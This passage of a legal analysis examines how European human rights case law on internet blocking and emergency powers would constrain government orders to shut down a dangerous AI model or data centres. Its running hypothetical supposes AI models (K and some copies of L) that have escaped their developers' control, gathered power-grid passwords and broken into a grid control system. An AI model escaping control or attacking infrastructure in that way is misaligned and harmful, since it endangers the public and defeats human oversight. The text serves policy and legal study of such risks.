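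The Strasbourg Court unanimously found a breach of freedom of expression. Turkish law allowed judges to block a publication if they had sufficient grounds to suspect that its content was criminal, but nobody suspected Yıldırım's site or Google Sites as a whole. Nothing in the file showed that anyone had told Google about the illegal content. The law did not require the judges in Denizli to look for a narrower block, and they failed to consider that blocking so much information would have "a significant collateral effect" on other users.

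The European Court of Human Rights' *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020) is even closer to the data centre example, because only shared equipment linked the two websites involved. Kharitonov ran a news site about electronic publishing, which an American company hosted at the same IP address as a collection of folk stories about cannabis. When the Russian authorities blocked that address in December 2012, Kharitonov's site became inaccessible too.

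Russia argued that the block had lasted less than three months and that the applicant could have published elsewhere. The Court still found a breach. It noted that a common online tool could have quickly given the regulator a list of the other sites on the server, but the law did not require the regulator to check. A data centre operator could presumably list its customers as easily, so a minister who closed the building without asking for that list would be open to a similar objection.

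Russia's Constitutional Court had blamed the hosting company for failing to act on the illegal content, and said the owners of blocked sites should first pursue their rights against the company. The Strasbourg Court pointed out that people who share a server may not know what else is on it. A hospital is in the same position, since it cannot inspect the AI models that other customers run in the same building.

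These judgments do not establish how much collateral harm is too much, because in both the Court found the law itself defective and so did not decide whether the block was necessary. Neither case involved a derogation, and the dangers were much smaller. A court would surely accept more disruption to prevent a national blackout than to suppress an insult or some folk stories. But checking for a narrower measure usually takes little time, so an emergency is a weak reason to skip that check.

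In a separate opinion in *Yıldırım*, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque wrote that blocking parts of the internet for whole populations "can never be justified", even for national security. The European Court of Human Rights has not adopted that absolute ban. But he also wrote that an indiscriminate block affecting lawful sites has no rational connection to its aim, and the Court used nearly the same words in *Kharitonov* to describe an arbitrary block.

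### Fifteen days without TikTok

A French case comes closer to a ruling on an emergency shutdown of a digital service. In May 2024 deadly riots broke out in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. The Prime Minister blocked TikTok there from 14 to 29 May, according to Blocman. A state of emergency began on 15 May and ended twelve days later, so the block outlasted it.

No statute allowed the block on the grounds the Prime Minister gave. He relied on an old doctrine of "exceptional circumstances", which, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains, lets the executive act without a legal basis, subject only to later review by a judge. On 1 April 2025 France's highest administrative court accepted that this could justify blocking a social network. The Conseil d'État's *In exceptional circumstances, the government may temporarily suspend access to a social network* sets out three conditions:

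1. The block must be essential for dealing with particularly serious events.
2. No technical alternative that would do less harm to rights and freedoms can be immediately available.
3. The block may last only as long as the authorities need to find such an alternative and put it in place.

The Prime Minister was justified in temporarily blocking TikTok because the riots were serious, the platform's algorithms had helped the disorder spread quickly, and no milder measure was immediately available. But the block was unlawful because he set no end date and tied it only to the continuing disorder. He should have let it last only until an alternative was available, such as restricting some of TikTok's functions with the company's help.

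By this reasoning, how broad an order can be depends on how much time officials have had. On Monday morning they may not know which servers K is using, and a court might accept closing a data centre for two or three hours while engineers find out. Once the engineers have a list, the rest of the building should reopen. Similarly, if K's developer could safely run it without internet access by Tuesday, users could have it back in that form.

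The case also shows that a short measure can end long before a court fully reviews it. The Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia* reports that a judge refused an urgent request to suspend the block because it was temporary, other means of communication still worked, and the petitioners had not shown immediate and concrete effects on themselves. The full ruling came ten months after the block had ended. Only an urgent application could affect a 72-hour halt order while it was in force. A hospital that had lost its records would find it easier than TikTok's users to show immediate harm.

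The Conseil d'État applied French law, and the Strasbourg Court might be less willing to accept the doctrine. An unwritten power to do whatever is essential does not obviously provide the clear legal framework that *Yıldırım* requires for blocking orders.

### Orders that leave out too much

A halt order made as narrow as possible in response to these cases could fail because it is too narrow. In *A and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights found that detaining only foreign terrorist suspects resulted in "failing adequately to address the problem", while placing a disproportionate burden on one group.

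The invented case could include a second system, Model L, with the same abilities as K. Some copies of L have also escaped control and collected grid passwords. A foreign company built K and a domestic company built L. The government isolates K but lets L run. If it has a milder way to make L safe, it should explain why that would not work for K. If it has none, a danger of the same kind remains. A judge could see this without secret intelligence.

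Technical differences could justify treating the two models differently:

- L's developer can still switch off every copy within minutes, and has shown this in a test.
- L has no connection to the internet or to other companies' networks.
- L repeatedly failed to break into a copy of the grid's control system, whereas K succeeded.
- L runs on a few servers that staff are watching constantly, while K's copies are spread over 1,200.

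Each of these affects how likely the model is to cause a blackout or how quickly someone could stop it. The owner's nationality directly affects neither, though it might matter indirectly, for example if a foreign developer refused to hand over its records or its home government forbade it to. The reason for the order would then be the missing records, and the government should treat a domestic company that withheld its records the same way.

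If investigators can examine only one model at a time, *A and Others* leaves a government some room to begin with the most serious source of danger, provided it has evidence for its choice. A minister should therefore record the comparison between K and L when making the order.

Courts would probably tolerate rougher distinctions here than in *A and Others*, which concerned years of detention without charge. A company that loses the use of one model for three days has a much weaker complaint. That complaint would be stronger if K stayed offline for six months while L remained on sale.

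Exemptions can cause a similar inconsistency. Suppose some of the 40 hospitals use K to read scans. If the government lets them keep using it as before, K still has a route out of the data centre. The exemption should protect the hospitals' records and other systems, and perhaps allow them a copy of K with no outside connection. A complete exemption for every essential service provider could defeat the order's purpose.

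### When copies of the model run abroad

The British government's main objection to a kill switch was that dangerous AI might still be available in other countries. Buying more British technology, as Mark Boost of the cloud company Civo recommended to Kelly, might help in the long run, but it would take far longer than 72 hours, so it is not an alternative to an emergency order.

The government's objection could defeat a halt order in some circumstances. Suppose K also runs in another country, and the copies there have the same passwords and could attack the grid just as easily. Isolating the domestic copies would then leave the chance of a blackout at 10%, so the order could not be strictly necessary, however little harm it did.

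But the copies may not be interchangeable. Those in the three data centres may have reached the internal networks of the banks and hospitals, whereas the grid operator can filter traffic from abroad. Suppose isolating the domestic copies lowers the chance of a blackout from 10% to 6%. That reduction is still valuable, and K's users would lose one product for three days. Strict necessity requires a measure to make a real contribution, but it would be odd to require the measure to remove the whole danger when no available measure could.

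*A and Others* also gives the objection little support. The United Kingdom could have treated British suspects the same way as foreign ones but chose not to. A State usually has no power to close a data centre in another country, so leaving such a centre out of the order is not arbitrary. The government would still have to use the means it has, such as asking internet providers to block K's traffic, warning the grid operator and seeking help from the other State.

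Foreign copies limit what a government can truthfully claim about the order. The evidence will not support a claim that the order will prevent an attack. The government can more safely say that it removes the copies within the government's reach while the grid operator changes its passwords. Foreign copies also weaken the case for broader orders. If they keep the chance of a blackout near 6% whatever the government does at home, closing the three data centres might lower it only to 5.5%, and the closure would harm the hospitals just as much.

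Ministers have proposed vendor-related directions that would deal with some foreign systems. The directions, set out in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would bind the customer, so they would apply whether the supplier was in the United Kingdom or abroad. They would help if the grid operator had bought access to a dangerous model, but not if a model that nobody in Britain had bought attacked the grid from outside.

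### What NC12 left to ministers and judges

Sobel's clause NC12, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, defined an AI system very broadly. That breadth matters more because the clause did not limit the minister to shutting down the system that had caused the emergency. In an emergency involving one AI system, the minister could have shut down "data centres, or AI systems used or deployed by a data centre", even if they had no connection with that system.

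All four orders in the hypothetical case would probably have fitted that wording. Even the order halting every AI system might have fitted it, except as applied to systems that had too few users or did not run in a data centre.

An emergency power can reasonably be drafted broadly, because nobody can predict which kind of system will cause trouble, and Parliament might not have time to amend a definition that turned out to be too narrow. NC12 also left the details to later regulations, which could have added limits. Even without such limits, the Human Rights Act requires British ministers to respect Convention rights and allows courts to review whether they have. NC12's failure to mention narrower measures was therefore less serious than the same omission in the Turkish law in *Yıldırım*, under which the judges never weighed the interests of other users.

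Still, the clause would have given a minister acting at 6 a.m. little guidance, and a judge would have had to set the limits afterwards. The government's vendor-related directions are more precise. The minister would have to consider a direction necessary and proportionate, and the direction would have to name the recipient, the supplier and the product. It would have to give reasons unless national security prevented this. The minister would normally consult the recipient and the supplier first.

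NC12 also had no exemption for hospitals, banks or other essential services. Large-scale disruption to such services counted as a catastrophic risk, but the clause did not require the minister to consider whether a shutdown would itself cause this. Closing the three data centres in the example might well cause such disruption.

The missing expiry date is a more serious weakness. A shutdown under NC12 would have lasted until somebody ended it, and the clause did not require the minister to let a data centre reopen once the danger had passed. In another Russian case, decided on the same day as *Kharitonov*, the European Court of Human Rights (2020) found that the authorities had acted unlawfully by refusing to lift a block after the illegal content was gone. The rule in *Baş* on fading emergencies also supports lifting a restriction when the reason for it no longer exists.

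Other British emergency powers have time limits. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after 30 days at most. In urgent cases, the government's amendments would let ministers make regulations extending vendor-related directions to new kinds of recipient without Parliament's prior approval, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. The 28-day limit would not apply to the directions themselves, but the Bill's rules on reviewing, varying and revoking directions would.

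Court review was the best part of NC12, because the High Court could have changed the minister's requirements. For example, a judge could have reduced a closure of three data centres to the isolation of 1,200 servers. Without that power, the judge would have faced a much harder choice between upholding the order and quashing it.

The right to apply depended on the enforcement powers and did not extend to customers. A hospital that used a closed data centre would have had to seek ordinary judicial review, and the clause gave it no right to be told the reasons for the closure. In *Kharitonov* the Court criticised Russian law for not requiring anyone to notify the owners of other sites affected by a block. It also found a breach of the right to an effective remedy, because the Russian courts had never examined how the block affected Kharitonov's site.

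Lord Clement-Jones has proposed a stronger appeal elsewhere in the Bill. A company penalised for disobeying a direction could ask a tribunal to decide the matter afresh, with arrangements for secret evidence. A similar appeal against the shutdown itself would be more useful to a company whose systems were already off.

### What an order should contain

An order against Model K would have a good chance of surviving if it included the following:

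1. **Named targets.** The order lists K's 1,200 servers and the three operators who must isolate them. It can extend to any other server on which investigators find K.
2. **Reasons.** It describes the evidence against K, as far as secrecy allows, and explains why the milder measures would not work in time.
3. **A short term.** It ends at 6 a.m. on Thursday. Ministers may renew it only with fresh reasons based on what investigators have learned since Monday.
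4. **Exemptions for essential services.** The hospitals and banks keep their records and payment systems. If K turns up on a hospital's server, the hospital moves to a backup before engineers disconnect it, unless an attack is about to happen.
5. **Prompt judicial review.** A judge is available within 24 hours to the developer, the operators and any customer who has lost a service. The judge can see the secret evidence and can narrow the order.
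6. **Relaxation.** Each server returns to use when engineers have cleared it, even if the order has not expired.
7. **Compensation.** People and companies that were not at fault can claim for serious losses that they can document.

Several of these resemble the eleven minimum conditions for a blocking law in Judge Pinto de Albuquerque's opinion, which include a limit on duration, notice with reasons and an appeal to a court. No judgment requires this exact list for a halt order or sets the limit at 72 hours. A different danger might justify a limit of two days or two weeks.

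Review within 24 hours may be the hardest part to provide, because officials might have little evidence by then and an open hearing could reveal how they had found K. *Pişkin* suggests that a simplified procedure can be acceptable at first if a court later examines the case properly. The judge could begin with questions that don't require intelligence evidence, such as whether the order affects the hospitals or whether engineers could isolate fewer servers, and return to the evidence about K before any renewal.

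Renewals should become harder to justify over time. After three days the grid has new passwords, so the original reason for the halt no longer applies. The government might still have a good case if investigators had found K in the water system, but it would need to explain that new danger and set a new term to match. After several months it would have had time to find a lasting solution, such as a repaired version of the model or a permanent law. If it had not found one, a court would expect it to explain why.

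The order could also expand. If engineers found K on 6,000 servers instead of 1,200, isolating all of them might be strictly necessary, even if some belonged to the banks. The government would then have to check that its notice to Strasbourg still covered the expanded order.
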